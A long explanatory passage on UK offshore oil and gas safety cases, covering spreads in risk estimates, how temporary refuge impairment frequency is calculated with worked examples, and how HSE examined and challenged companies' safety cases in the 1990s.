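The frequencies differed by up to four orders of magnitude. For the rupture of one 10-inch pipe, the lowest estimate was 2 in 100 million a year and the highest was 4 in 10,000. Much of this variation came from simple differences in what the teams thought they were assessing. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 8,000 hours a year, while another assumed 20 hours. For a different pipe, the assumed length ranged from 10 metres to 1,000. Teams also used different databases, or took different numbers from the same one.

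The organisers then fixed the lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The ratio between the highest and lowest estimates fell from 20,000 to about 6 for the 10-inch pipe, and was now 100 or less for seven of the 11 scenarios. But it was still 14,000 for the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks, because one team had included three causes of failure for which no data existed and had to guess how often they occurred. For the rupture of a truck's tank, the ratio rose from about 150 to about 3,000.

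The teams also disagreed about consequences. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that part of the roof would fail. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that such definitions and input assumptions were probably the most important source of uncertainty.

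Five teams produced comparable maps of individual risk. These show the risk to a person who stays in one place all year, so they do not give an IRPA for a worker who comes and goes. The average radius of the area where this risk exceeded 1 in 100,000 a year was 125, 530, 545, 565 and 1,310 metres. Three of the radii were close together, but even small differences matter near a limit. The Dutch limit for existing plants was 1 in 100,000 a year, so if the areas were circles, a house 550 metres from the centre would have failed in two teams' analyses and passed in the other three.

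The teams that calculated frequencies agreed much better on the ranking of the risks. They largely agreed on which scenarios were most likely and fully agreed on which was least likely.

The size of the spread does not carry over directly to oil platforms. An operator knows the length of its own pipes, and a fire beside an accommodation block is a different problem from ammonia drifting over a town. But an offshore analyst also has to estimate how a fire spreads and whether people escape, which leaves more room for disagreement.

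### What this means for a pass-or-fail limit

In the invented example of the process operator, fires and refuge failures contribute 2.0 in 10,000 of the total risk of 4.4 in 10,000. Both contributions begin with an ignited leak, so if another analyst estimated ten times as many ignited leaks, they would rise to 20 in 10,000. The total would then be 22.4 in 10,000, more than twice HSE's limit. If the second analyst estimated a tenth as many leaks, the total would be well within the limit, but it would fall only to 2.6 in 10,000 because the risk from other hazards would not change.

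Offshore analysts may agree more closely than this. Crawley and colleagues compared their quick method with detailed analyses of ten BP and Shell installations, and the individual risks usually agreed to within a factor of two. However, they had derived parts of the method from existing detailed analyses. The comparison therefore shows that a few days' work can reproduce the companies' results, but it is weaker evidence that those results are right.

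Even an uncertainty of a factor of two matters when an estimate is near a limit. One of their made-up case studies is a modern platform with an IRPA of 0.83 in 1,000, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 1.7 in 1,000. Connecting three new fields to the platform raises the estimate to 0.98, and fitting valves on the seabed to isolate the new pipelines lowers it to 0.84. These changes are more reliable than the figures because most of the errors are the same in all three calculations. The company can reasonably conclude that the valves are worth considering, but not that a risk of 0.98 in 1,000 is safe because it is below 1 in 1,000.

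Crawley and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the risk estimates by plotting results on a chart with bands such as "possibly intolerable", which they offered only as guidance. A company that wants a firm limit can leave a margin instead. If it thinks its estimate could be three times too low, it needs a calculated risk of about 1 in 3,000 to be reasonably confident that the true risk is below 1 in 1,000. The margin has to cover differences between analysts as well as the uncertainty reported by the analyst who made the estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which the teams' estimates differed by much more than their own error ranges.

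## Temporary refuge impairment frequency and how it is calculated

An installation can meet a limit on individual risk and still have a poor refuge, so companies also calculated how often per year the refuge would fail. This figure is called the temporary refuge impairment frequency (TRIF), and HSE's benchmark applies to it. HSE's *Temporary refuges on offshore installations* (2022) describes TRIF as a "surrogate for societal risk", which is the risk of accidents that kill many people at once.

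The calculation traces each possible accident from its cause, as an individual risk calculation does. It stops when the refuge fails, so it gives a frequency of failure rather than a number of deaths.

### The parts of the refuge

The benchmark covers the whole refuge system, so the analyst has to consider how each part could fail. The table lists examples of these failures.

| Part | What it has to do | How it might fail |
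|---|---|---|
| Muster point | Keep people alive and able to think until they leave | Smoke comes in through the ventilation |
| Access routes | Stay passable while people gather | Fire cuts off the only stairway |
| Command facilities | Show how the incident is developing and let people call for help | An explosion cuts the cables |
| Escape routes | Stay passable briefly, perhaps an hour later | Heat makes the walkway to the lifeboats unusable |
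| Supporting structure | Hold all of this up | Fire weakens the steel below the accommodation block |

Mansfield considered the platform's structure a key part of the assessment, because an intact refuge is no use if the platform collapses. Pape also allowed for secondary muster points on platforms where an accident could cut some people off from the main one.

An analyst who looks only at the walls of the accommodation block will underestimate the impairment frequency. If the block can withstand a fire for two hours but the fire blocks the way to the lifeboats and helideck after 30 minutes, the people inside are trapped.

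### What counts as impairment

A refuge is impaired if it becomes dangerous to life before people have had the time they need in it. If they need 15 minutes to gather, 20 to assess and decide, and 25 to board and launch the lifeboats, they need the refuge for 60 minutes, so it is impaired if it fills with smoke after 50.

HSE's later work uses a stricter test than survival. The 2022 report treats a refuge as impaired once its air has deteriorated so much that people can no longer carry out safety-related functions. Someone has to read the instruments and decide whether to abandon the platform, and people can lose the ability to do this well before they die.

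The definition of impairment makes a large difference for carbon monoxide, which binds to haemoglobin, the substance in blood that carries oxygen. HSE's vulnerability guidance recommends keeping the share of haemoglobin bound to the gas below 10 per cent during a long stay in the refuge, and associates that level with headaches and impaired vision. Smokers may already be at 5 per cent when they arrive. Deaths begin at 40 to 50 per cent, so an analyst who counts the refuge as failed only when people start to die would allow at least four times as much carbon monoxide in occupants' blood as the guidance recommends.

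### From a leak to a failed refuge

The analyst first lists the events that could lead to a failure. Most involve oil or gas, and HSE groups these into process leaks, leaks from pipelines and risers (the pipes between the seabed and the platform), and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well). Ship collisions, extreme waves and dropped loads can also damage the structure without a fire.

For each kind of leak, the analyst multiplies its frequency by the chance that it ignites, the chance that the fire escalates, and the chance that the refuge then fails within the required time. The sum over all events is the temporary refuge impairment frequency (TRIF). The table shows an invented platform whose refuge has to last one hour, and combines the chances of escalation and refuge failure into one.

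| Initiating event | Events per year | Chance of ignition | Chance that the fire escalates and the refuge fails | Refuge failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process leak | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.00020 |
| Riser leak | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.00016 |
| Blowout | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.00012 |
| Structural events | | | | 0.00005 |
| Total | | | | 0.00053 |

The temporary refuge impairment frequency (TRIF) is 5.3 in 10,000 a year, or about one failure in 1,900 years, so this platform meets the benchmark of 1 in 1,000 a year.

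Process leaks on this platform are 50 times as common as riser leaks but contribute only slightly more to the total frequency of refuge failure, because a riser fire usually causes the refuge to fail. If a valve that shuts off the pipeline reduced the chance of refuge failure in a riser fire from 0.8 to 0.2, it would prevent 0.00012 failures a year. The company would have to eliminate 60 per cent of process leaks to get the same benefit. Such comparisons are often more useful than the total.

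The combined figure of 0.1 for process leaks could arise if one ignited leak in four spreads to other parts of the platform, giving 0.0005 such fires a year, and the refuge fails in 40 per cent of those fires.

If 30 per cent of the spreading fires are larger than the refuge was designed to withstand and always make it fail, they cause 0.00015 failures a year. The refuge is designed to withstand the other 70 per cent, or 0.00035 fires a year, but it fails in one of every seven because a ventilation damper sticks or a door does not seal. This adds 0.00005 failures a year and brings the total for process leaks to 0.0002.

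The two figures are worth keeping separate because they call for different remedies. Better maintenance can prevent most failures within the design. To prevent the rest, the company needs to strengthen the refuge or make fires smaller, for example by adding valves that limit the gas that can feed each fire.

### How much depends on ignition

Doubling the ignition probabilities in the example raises the contribution from the three kinds of leak from 0.00048 to 0.00096. The contribution from structural events does not change, so the TRIF rises to 0.00101, or 1.01 in 1,000, which is just over the benchmark.

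An error of this size is quite possible. Mansfield noted that the usual assumption that large leaks are more likely to ignite than small ones came mainly from onshore experience. Equipment and possible ignition sources are much closer together offshore, so he suggested that analysts reconsider what counts as a large leak. He also expected a shortage of offshore data to make some calculated risks unrealistically high.

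Using averages can introduce another error. Suppose that nine in ten process leaks are small, and that one in 90 small leaks ignites, but these fires never threaten the refuge. One in ten large leaks ignites, and one in five of the resulting fires causes the refuge to fail. Large leaks then cause 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002 refuge failures a year, as in the table.

If the analyst instead averages over all the leaks, the chance of ignition is 0.02, and the chance that a fire would defeat the refuge is also 0.02. The result is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00004, a fifth of the correct figure. It is too low because the leaks most likely to ignite are also the most dangerous once ignited.

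The example also leaves out unignited gas that drifts into the refuge, which Pape expected companies to include. If one in 20 unignited riser leaks filled the refuge with gas, this would add 0.002 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00009 failures a year and raise the TRIF to 6.2 in 10,000.

### Smoke and gas getting in

Analysts estimate the chance that smoke or gas will make the refuge fail largely by modelling how quickly it gets in. HSE's *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges* sets out a method in which the analyst takes leakage measurements from a pressure test, works out how quickly outside air replaces the air in the refuge, calculates how much gas or smoke builds up, and then estimates its effect on people.

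HSE's *Testing regime for offshore TR-HVAC fire dampers & TR pressurisation requirements* (2006) calls refuges "leaky boxes", with air passing through doors, windows, gaps in the cladding and the drains of unused cabins where the water seal has dried up. Companies usually assumed a leakage rate of 0.35 air changes an hour, meaning the air entering in an hour equals 35 per cent of the refuge's volume. New refuges were built to 0.25. In 2017 the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, published a standard test method, *Guidance on integrity testing for offshore installation temporary refuges*.

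The model treats the refuge as a single, well-mixed room. If the concentration outside stays constant and the air inside is clean at the start, the concentration inside after *t* hours is:

inside concentration = outside concentration × (1 − e^(−*at*))

Here *a* is the number of air changes per hour. Emery (2019), in *A Comprehensive TR Gas Ingress Study Over Multiple Facilities*, explains that analysts typically count the refuge as impaired when flammable gas reaches half its lower flammable limit, the lowest concentration at which it can burn in air. The formula then gives these times:

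| Gas outside, as a share of the flammable limit | Time to impairment at 0.35 air changes an hour | Time to impairment at 0.25 air changes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 119 minutes | 166 minutes |
| 150% | 70 minutes | 97 minutes |
| 200% | 49 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 400% | 23 minutes | 32 minutes |

At an outside gas concentration of 200 per cent, the older refuge fails a one-hour test and the new one passes. If the analyst raised the threshold for impairment to the full flammable limit inside the refuge, the older refuge would last more than three hours instead of 70 minutes at an outside concentration of 150 per cent.

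These times assume that the ventilation has shut down. If the fans keep running at a hypothetical ten air changes an hour, gas at 200 per cent of the limit impairs the refuge in less than two minutes. The dampers that close the ducts are therefore critical, and most safety cases claimed that they would work about 99 per cent of the time. HSE inspectors examined 17 ventilation systems in 2005 and 2006 and found serious defects in eight and minor ones in another five, mostly dampers that did not operate as designed. In several recent cases, detectors in the air intakes had also taken minutes to detect gas.

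In the worked example, the refuge fails in one of every seven process fires that spread but stay within what it was designed to withstand. If poor maintenance raised this to one in two, the actual TRIF would rise from 5.3 to about 6.6 in 10,000, but the calculated figure would not change until someone tested the dampers and corrected the input.

The gas concentration outside the refuge is harder to estimate than the leakage. Emery's study covered 24 platforms and compared a simple model, in which the gas travels straight to the refuge, with 129 detailed simulations of airflow around decks and walls. In most cases, the detailed simulations gave lower concentrations. For one release of 34 kilograms a second, the simple model gave a concentration at the refuge of 441 per cent of the flammable limit, and a refuge with 0.35 air changes an hour would last 21 minutes. One detailed simulation gave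 139 per cent, at which the same refuge would last 76 minutes. In another, the gas missed the refuge.

The simple model can be less pessimistic than a detailed simulation. For a leak pointing straight at a refuge wall with nothing in the way, Emery's detailed simulation gave 1,762 per cent, compared with 389 per cent from the simple model.

Emery looked for credible worst cases, but calculating a TRIF also requires estimating how often they occur. If winds carry gas to the refuge for a third of the year, and the gas is concentrated enough to impair the refuge within the hour in half of those conditions, the chance of failure is one in six. Assuming the worst wind in every scenario would overstate the TRIF.

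### Heat

A refuge can keep out smoke and still become too hot. To model this, HSE first calculates how heat coming through the wall from a fire, together with the occupants' body heat, warms the air inside. It then estimates, minute by minute, how the occupants' bodies respond. In HSE's examples, the refuge counts as impaired when an average occupant's core temperature reaches 38 °C or they have lost 7.5 per cent of their body weight in water.

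In one example, 100 people are in a refuge, and a fire heats one insulated wall at 10 kilowatts per square metre. If all the moisture from their breath and sweat stays in the air, the air becomes saturated after about half an hour, sweat no longer cools them effectively, and impairment occurs in just under two hours. If none of the moisture affects the humidity, the model predicts no impairment in 12 hours. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and HSE calls the first assumption conservative. If a platform needs two hours to evacuate, the choice of assumption determines whether the fire counts towards the TRIF.

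The insulation is another source of uncertainty. Many refuges have walls rated A60, which means that the far side heats up by no more than 140 °C on average in a one-hour furnace test. The rating comes from ship safety rules, and the test represents burning timber, paper or cotton. An oil or gas fire heats up faster and burns hotter. HSE modelled a typical panel in a test that represents such a fire, using two plausible values for how well the insulation conducts heat. The inside face passed the 140 °C limit after about 40 minutes with the higher value, but never passed it with the lower one. HSE added that few existing refuges were rated for jet fires, in which gas burns as it escapes under pressure.

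HSE chose a model from occupational health, rather than a less demanding model of fire survival, because people in a refuge have to make decisions. In one set of tests that HSE cites, healthy men in business clothes took 300 minutes to collapse at 50 °C, but someone close to collapse would be unfit to organise an evacuation.

Analysts also have to decide whether to combine the effects of heat and smoke. Some add the fractions of each limiting dose, so a person who has had 60 per cent of the carbon monoxide limit and 60 per cent of the heat limit is at 120 per cent, and the refuge counts as failed. Analysts who treat the two separately would not count it as failed, because neither dose has reached its limit. HSE found it unclear whether adding the fractions was valid and suggested treating them separately as an alternative.

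### How the required time changes the total

Requiring a longer endurance time barely changes the chance of failure in accidents that destroy the refuge within minutes, but raises it considerably where heat or smoke builds up slowly. Suppose the refuge in the worked example must last two hours instead of one. The chance that it fails might rise from 0.1 to 0.15 in process fires, from 0.8 to 0.9 in riser fires and from 0.4 to 0.7 in blowouts, which can burn for a long time. The TRIF would then be 0.0003 + 0.00018 + 0.00021 + 0.00005 = 0.00074, an increase of 40 per cent.

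The calculation considers only whether a refuge lasts for the required time. If that time is 60 minutes, a refuge that fails after 59 minutes counts the same as one that fails after five, although most people might have left by the 59th minute. A refuge that lasts 61 minutes counts as a complete success, even if the evacuation is running late.

TRIF is also a frequency per calendar year, no matter how few days people spend on the platform, as HSE's *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)* makes clear.

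### What TRIF leaves out

An explosion can kill people beside the plant without affecting the TRIF if the refuge remains intact. If the analyst counts a blocked access route as a failure of the system, the TRIF includes accidents that stop people from reaching the refuge, but it still leaves out people killed by the first blast or fire.

The TRIF also leaves out much of what can go wrong after people leave the refuge. Mansfield pointed out that crews can struggle to launch lifeboats safely in bad weather, and that rescuers can struggle to get people out of them. If a refuge lasted the full hour and all its occupants reached the boats, the event would not count towards the TRIF even if some of them then drowned.

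These omissions can matter when a company chooses between designs. If it moves the refuge further from the process equipment, the TRIF will probably fall, but people working near the equipment will have to travel further through a fire to reach the refuge. The company also needs the individual-risk calculation to see whether the move makes these workers safer overall. Norwegian operators partly addressed this problem by setting separate limits for several main safety functions, including escape routes and the load-bearing structure.

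TRIF is also a weak measure of societal risk because it ignores how many people are inside the refuge. Suppose half the occupants die whenever a refuge fails. A refuge that holds 200 people and fails once in 2,000 years has an expected loss of 0.05 deaths a year. For one that holds 20 people and fails once in 1,000 years, the expected loss is 0.01. The smaller platform has twice the TRIF and is only just at the benchmark, but expected deaths on the larger one are five times as high.

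## How the regulator examined and challenged safety cases

HSE could not judge a safety case by its totals alone, because a refuge failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 a year may depend on a single guess about ignition. Its assessors had to work out which assumptions most affected the results and decide whether to believe them. In the first round, they had two years to do this for more than 200 installations.

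### From submission to decision

HSE agreed the procedure beforehand with the associations that represented oil companies, drilling contractors and rig owners. HSE's 1995 evaluation of the Regulations and Hudson's progress report describe the main steps:

1. The company submits the case, and HSE checks that it contains enough information for a detailed assessment.
2. A case manager divides the work among specialists in subjects such as structures, pipelines, explosions and evacuation.
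3. A specialist who has a concern discusses it informally with the company. If that does not settle the matter, HSE sends a formal "issue note".
4. The company replies with more information, a new analysis or a promise to change something on the installation.
5. The case manager recommends acceptance or refusal. Senior managers decide, and HSE writes to the company and to the workforce's representatives.

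A Level 1 issue note means HSE cannot accept the case until the company resolves the issue, and a Level 2 note means the issue might prevent acceptance. HSE uses Levels 3 and 4 to request information and confirm progress.

HSE promised not to reject a case without first giving the company a chance to deal with the problem. If HSE still rejected the case, it would explain why and invite the company to discuss what to do next. The company could also ask for an internal review by the members of the Executive, the statutory body at the head of HSE, but no company had done so by March 1995.

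HSE did more on-site checking before accepting a safety case if the installation was new or had undergone major changes, according to Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002), an Australian government official's review of the British system. Wilkinson knew of well-run installations with poor safety cases, and of poor installations whose cases made them look better than they were. After acceptance, HSE drew up a rolling three-year inspection plan for each installation, partly to check that the company was doing what it had promised.

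Under the 1992 Regulations, companies also had to resubmit their cases every three years, and HSE expected about 60 revised cases a year from 1997, according to Hansard (1995). Under the 2015 Regulations, a company must review its case thoroughly at least every five years and send the regulator a summary, as HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains.

### What assessors ask about risk

HSE has published the principles its assessors use. The 2006 edition, *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, contains 36 principles. It came out a decade after the first round, but HSE described it as the distilled experience of its offshore division.

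Under Principle 5, a company's method and criteria for judging major accident risks "should be clear". If the company calculates individual risk, it should include every source of risk, including ordinary occupational accidents. HSE notes that the offshore industry has typically used 1 in 1,000 a year as the highest tolerable individual risk, and it describes the three bands from its nuclear guidance as one possible approach. An assessor can compare a company's limit with that figure and those bands, but HSE gives no other test of whether the limit is strict enough.

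HSE allows a company to set aside minor risks early on, but the company must explain how it chose them and must not divide a large risk into pieces that each look trivial. In an invented example, a company ignores any accident with a frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year. Leaks from one system have a combined frequency of 2 in 10,000 a year, but the company splits the system into 40 sections, each with a frequency of 5 in a million a year. Every section falls below the cut-off, so the company leaves the whole system out of the analysis.

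Assessors also look for people whose risk is well above the installation's average, and for conclusions that ignore uncertainty. They pay particular attention when a company uses QRA to justify leaving out an improvement. If good practice or engineering judgement favours the improvement, the company has to explain in detail why it disagrees.

HSE valued preventing one death at £1 million for companies that weighed the cost of an improvement against the deaths it would prevent. Offshore companies typically multiplied this figure by six to allow for the legal test of gross disproportion, and HSE treated the resulting £6 million as a minimum.

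Suppose a new fire-protection system costs £2 million and prevents 0.02 deaths a year. Over 20 years it prevents 0.4 deaths, at a cost of £5 million per death prevented, so the company should install it. If the platform has only ten years left, the cost rises to £10 million per death prevented, and the company can argue against installing it. But HSE would normally reject this argument if the system is recognised good practice, because it would not usually accept a lower standard.

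Principle 23 requires criteria for the refuge's integrity and for how long it must last. The company must show that the refuge meets them, taking account of structural collapse, loss of life support and loss of command or communications. HSE gives no failure rate in this principle, so an assessor who wants to compare the company's figure with 1 in 1,000 must take that benchmark from another source.

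### The first round, 1993 to 1995

Companies had until 30 November 1993 to submit safety cases for existing installations. HSE counted 216 cases, all submitted on time. The minister's answer in Hansard's *offshore safety* gives 215, one of which was delayed in transit from Norway and arrived late.

HSE and the industry chose 64 cases to assess early, so that each company could learn from one assessment before HSE looked closely at its other cases. HSE had planned to complete 118 assessments of existing installations by the end of March 1995, but by then it had completed 92 and accepted 89 cases. It had accepted 225 by the deadline of 30 November 1995, according to *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996). Baily, who worked on the assessments at HSE, reported that it had not refused any.

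HSE therefore accepted 136 cases in the last eight months, or about 17 a month, compared with fewer than six a month between the submission deadline and March 1995. This does not show that HSE lowered its standards to finish on time, because Hudson had reported in 1994 that many assessments were complete except for one or two technical subjects, and companies could apply the lessons of the early cases to the rest. But the deadline for finishing must have put pressure on both HSE and the companies.

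By March 1995 HSE had issued 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes, and companies had resolved all but 43 of them. HSE analysed the notes for a limited number of cases and found that about 45 per cent concerned engineering, 40 per cent hazard analysis and risk assessment, and 15 per cent management. About one note in ten led to a tangible safety improvement, while the rest led only to clarification or further information.

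Some of the changes were substantial, with costs from about £10,000 to about £8 million. These examples come from HSE's evaluation:

| Installation | What HSE questioned | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling rig | Whether risks were tolerable, and the lack of commitment to upgrading | Withdrew the case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain |
| Drilling rig | Fundamental flaws in the use of QRA | Did substantial further analysis and resubmitted parts of the case |
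| Drilling rig | Access to lifeboats during a fire | Agreed to add heat protection to the routes |
| Floating production platform | Catastrophic failure of the moorings | Replaced six mooring lines |
| Fixed platform | Emergency power for the refuge's ventilation | Modified the power supply |

The absence of refusals is a poor measure of how strict HSE was, as the withdrawn case shows. Companies could withdraw a case they expected to fail or, if they could afford it, promise improvements. HSE also used its enforcement powers once during this period, serving an improvement notice on one installation.

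### How much safer the installations became

HSE compared the companies' own estimates of individual risk before and after planned improvements on 13 installations. Five of them show the range:

| Installation | Start-up | Annual risk before | Annual risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete platform | 1970 | 2.5 in 1,000 | 0.62 in 1,000 |
| Steel platform | 1978 | 3.9 in 1,000 | 0.83 in 1,000 |
| Steel platform | 1978 | 2.2 in 1,000 | 0.52 in 1,000 |
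| Steel platform | 1993 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 0.44 in 1,000 |
| Normally unattended platform | 1990 | 5.2 in 1,000 | 5.2 in 1,000 |

Seven of the 13 installations started with a risk above 1 in 1,000 a year. After the planned work, only the unattended platform would still be above that level. Expected deaths on all 13 fell by about 70 per cent, from 4 to 1.19 a year. The concrete platform and the two from 1978, which appear to be the oldest in the table, accounted for 82 per cent of that reduction.

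HSE warned that these estimates were uncertain, that it had not tested whether the sample was representative, and that commercial changes and other rules probably contributed to the reduction. HSE also made the comparison before some of the work was done. Baily later wrote that the safety case regime had reduced average individual risk by about 70 per cent, a stronger claim than the evaluation supports.

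The starting figures also look high. The 13 installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so similar risks elsewhere would have meant about 50 deaths a year across the industry, or the toll of a Piper Alpha every three or four years. Either the sample contained unusually dangerous platforms or some of the estimates were too high. If companies overestimated the initial risk, they may also have overestimated how much their improvements reduced it.

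It is unclear whether any worker on the unattended platform faced a risk above the limit. In this comparison, HSE defined individual risk as the risk to someone continuously exposed, which would overstate the risk to a worker who visited for a few weeks a year. But HSE's total for expected deaths appears to count two full crews for each installation, which suggests that the individual risk figures already allowed for time ashore.

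### Testing the analysis behind a figure

The clearest published account of how assessors questioned a calculation concerns explosion analysis. In *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases*, Brighton, Fearnley and Brearley (1995) reviewed the methods they had seen as HSE assessors.

Assessors first examined how companies had estimated leaks. Some companies had analysed only large holes, for example those wider than 25 millimetres, without showing that smaller leaks were harmless. In a typical analysis, 90 per cent of leaks are small, so this could leave out most of them. Others had not counted the valves, flanges and pumps that might leak, and their estimates rose significantly when they did. For an existing platform, assessors could also compare the predicted number of leaks with the number that had occurred, which in some cases led to higher estimates.

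Assessors then checked whether a model suited the problem. Several drilling rig owners used a simple formula for explosion pressure, assuming that walls would give way at 0.2 to 0.4 bar and relieve the blast. The formula was valid only for light panels that opened below 0.02 bar, so the walls needed at least ten times as much pressure to open. On one new platform design, a simple model predicted an explosion pressure of 0.5 bar, but a model that included small pipes and cable trays predicted 3 bar, with a local peak of 6 bar.

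Companies also disagreed about the explosion pressure that equipment could survive. Some said damage began at 0.3 bar and was almost complete at 0.6 bar, while others claimed there would be no significant damage below 1 bar. An explosion of 0.8 bar would therefore wreck a module in one company's analysis and leave it largely intact in another's.

Brighton and colleagues concluded that differences in calculated risk between platforms might reflect methods and assumptions more than real differences in safety. As a rough check, they devised an index based on how much oil, condensate and gas each platform held relative to its area. They weighted gas ten times as heavily as oil and compared the index with each platform's calculated risk. After discussions, some operators redid their analyses, and the results changed significantly.

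HSE let a company keep a simple model if the company showed that a much worse explosion would not change its conclusions. This was a sensible compromise, but many offshore analyses were difficult to test in this way, and important assumptions were sometimes buried in supporting documents.

### Did HSE ever challenge a company's limit?

HSE's 1995 evaluation gives one brief example of such a challenge. HSE questioned how the operator of a fixed oil and gas platform justified its "Upper Boundary for ALARP", the level above which it would treat a risk as intolerable. The operator brought safety upgrades forward by up to a year, including fire protection for structural supports. HSE did not publish the boundary figure or its objection, or say whether the operator changed the figure.

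There seems to be no published example of HSE making a company adopt a stricter numerical limit. HSE did not refuse any safety case in the first round, for a weak criterion or any other reason. It may have challenged other limits informally or in unpublished issue notes.

HSE objected to some companies' arguments about the refuge. Hudson described early cases in which the calculated risk of refuge failure was not ALARP, and the companies tried to justify it by saying that people could use breathing apparatus after a major fire. HSE wanted an integrated solution, which might combine better fire protection and ventilation with less fuel on the platform, faster shutdown and fewer people aboard during dangerous work.

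### The unattended platforms

The best-documented challenge was to how companies calculated temporary refuge impairment frequency (TRIF), not to the limit they compared it with. In circular SPC/Enforcement/172, HSE told its inspectors that some duty holders and consultants were reducing the figure for normally unattended installations, which are platforms that people visit only for maintenance or repairs. The companies multiplied the yearly TRIF by the share of the year when people were present, but still reported the result as a figure per year.

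Suppose a refuge is likely to fail twice in 1,000 years and people are on the platform for 40 days a year. The company calculates 0.002 × 40 ÷ 365 = 0.00022, or 2.2 in 10,000 a year. The result is less than a quarter of the benchmark of 1 in 1,000, but the refuge's actual failure rate is twice the benchmark.

The smaller number is the yearly frequency of refuge failures while people are aboard, if failures are equally likely on any day. A company might reasonably ask why it should spend money to protect an empty building. HSE held that time aboard belongs in the calculation of individual risk and not in TRIF, so a company cannot fairly compare a figure for 40 days with the benchmark.

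Mixing the two calculations can also cause an analyst to count absence twice. If half the people in the refuge die when it fails, a worker who is aboard for all 40 days has an annual risk of 0.002 × 40 ÷ 365 × 0.5 = 0.00011 from refuge failure. An analyst who starts with the reduced TRIF and multiplies by 40 ÷ 365 again gets 0.000012, about a ninth of the correct figure.

Failures may also be more likely when people are working on the platform, because maintenance can cause leaks. If half of this refuge's failures happened during visits, the frequency of failures with people aboard would be 1 in 1,000 a year, more than four times the reduced figure.

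Even individual risk can look low just because people spend little time on a platform. In its assessment principles, HSE therefore recommends considering such risks over an "occupied year", as if someone were aboard all year. On that basis, the worker's risk from refuge failure in this example would be 0.002 × 0.5, or 1 in 1,000. This approach matters most for maintenance crews who visit many similar platforms, since each platform adds to their total risk.

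If an inspector found that a company had reduced its TRIF in this way, and the full figure was at or near 1 in 1,000, HSE wanted the company to review the calculation and how it defined, built and protected the refuge. The company then had to identify improvements and make those needed to bring the risk to ALARP. Inspectors could get help from HSE's fire, explosion and risk specialists.

HSE allowed a company to recalculate with less pessimistic assumptions only if it documented and justified every change in a revised safety case. The company could not "merely re-calculate TRIF downwards with no justification". Suppose drifting gas accounts for 1.8 of the 2 failures in 1,000 years because the analyst assumed that the wind always blew towards the refuge. If reliable weather records show that it does so for only a third of the year, the company could justify reducing the gas contribution to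 0.6 and the total to 0.8 in 1,000 years.

A company can still bias the result by correcting only its pessimistic assumptions. If it uses better wind data but continues to assume that untested ventilation dampers work 99 per cent of the time, each change may be justified while the total risk estimate becomes too low. An assessor therefore also needs to question the assumptions the company did not change.

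HSE did not say in the circular how many companies had made the error, who they were or whether any platform needed rebuilding.

### What limited HSE's power to challenge

HSE's offshore division was still recruiting when the first cases arrived. Brighton and colleagues wrote that the 1995 deadline strictly limited the resources available for each case. Hudson admitted that assessors at first examined some cases in too much detail, duplicated each other's work and issued too many notes. HSE responded by training assessors, concentrating on the most important issues and raising concerns informally before putting them in writing. It tested selected parts of each analysis, especially where risks were high or the approach was new.

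The deadline gave HSE a lot of power over companies, but HSE also used the number of acceptances as a main measure of whether the new system was working. Refusing many cases near the deadline would have shut down platforms and made HSE's programme look like a failure. Accepting cases on the promise of improvements avoided both outcomes.

Companies' promises to make safety improvements were not always easy to enforce. Baily reported in 1996 that companies were reconsidering some of them because market conditions had changed and they now saw other ways to achieve the same aims. HSE had to assess complex arguments for these alternatives while checking that other promised work was going ahead. Its inspectors had already used their legal powers to make one company keep its promise to distribute essential information about controlling hazards.

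By March 1995 HSE had received 13 safety cases for new designs, some of them too late in the project for its comments to have much effect. Companies could submit earlier, but with less detail. The 2005 Regulations replaced the design safety case with an earlier notification, which HSE comments on but does not formally accept.

HSE's dependence on the company's model was the hardest limitation to remove. Drawing on his time as head of HSE's offshore division, Whewell reports in *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience* that the results depended so heavily on assumptions that experts could manipulate them to get the answer they wanted. He adds that consultants often did the calculations with little connection to the people who ran the platform, and that companies used the results to argue against further improvements.

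In response, HSE encouraged companies to rely more on good engineering practice and qualitative assessment, and to use QRA mainly for comparing options. This approach makes it harder for a company to win an argument by changing one uncertain number. It also requires assessors to know good practice, so HSE still needs engineers who can disagree with a company's experts.

Wilkinson accepted that an operator will always know its installation better than the regulator. He thought a competent regulator could still make a difference, because a company that expects difficult questions will prepare its case more carefully. He described one company that spent about £6 million after finding that long stretches of pressure-relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves. Another built a separate accommodation platform at the end of a 70-metre bridge. Both decisions came from the companies' own work on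 their safety cases. HSE thought this indirect effect might be as great as the effect of its formal assessments, but could not measure it.

### Who could read the cases

Workers had some access to safety cases through their elected safety representatives. Companies had to consult these representatives and give them a summary of the case's main features and any remedial work. Under the 2005 Regulations, the company also has to show in the safety case how it consulted them.

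Workers with access to safety cases did not always understand them. For HSE's 1995 evaluation, researchers at Aberdeen University collected 1,102 questionnaires, mostly from workers at heliports. More than a fifth of workers thought HSE was responsible for writing the safety cases. About a third of safety representatives felt inadequately informed, and few regularly used their rights beyond reading the case. Even so, 72 per cent of workers said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks.

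Managers told the same researchers that they struggled to turn such complex documents into information workers could use. QRA was a particular obstacle because it was technical. Baily suggested shorter cases with the technical detail in appendices, or separate summaries for each group of workers.

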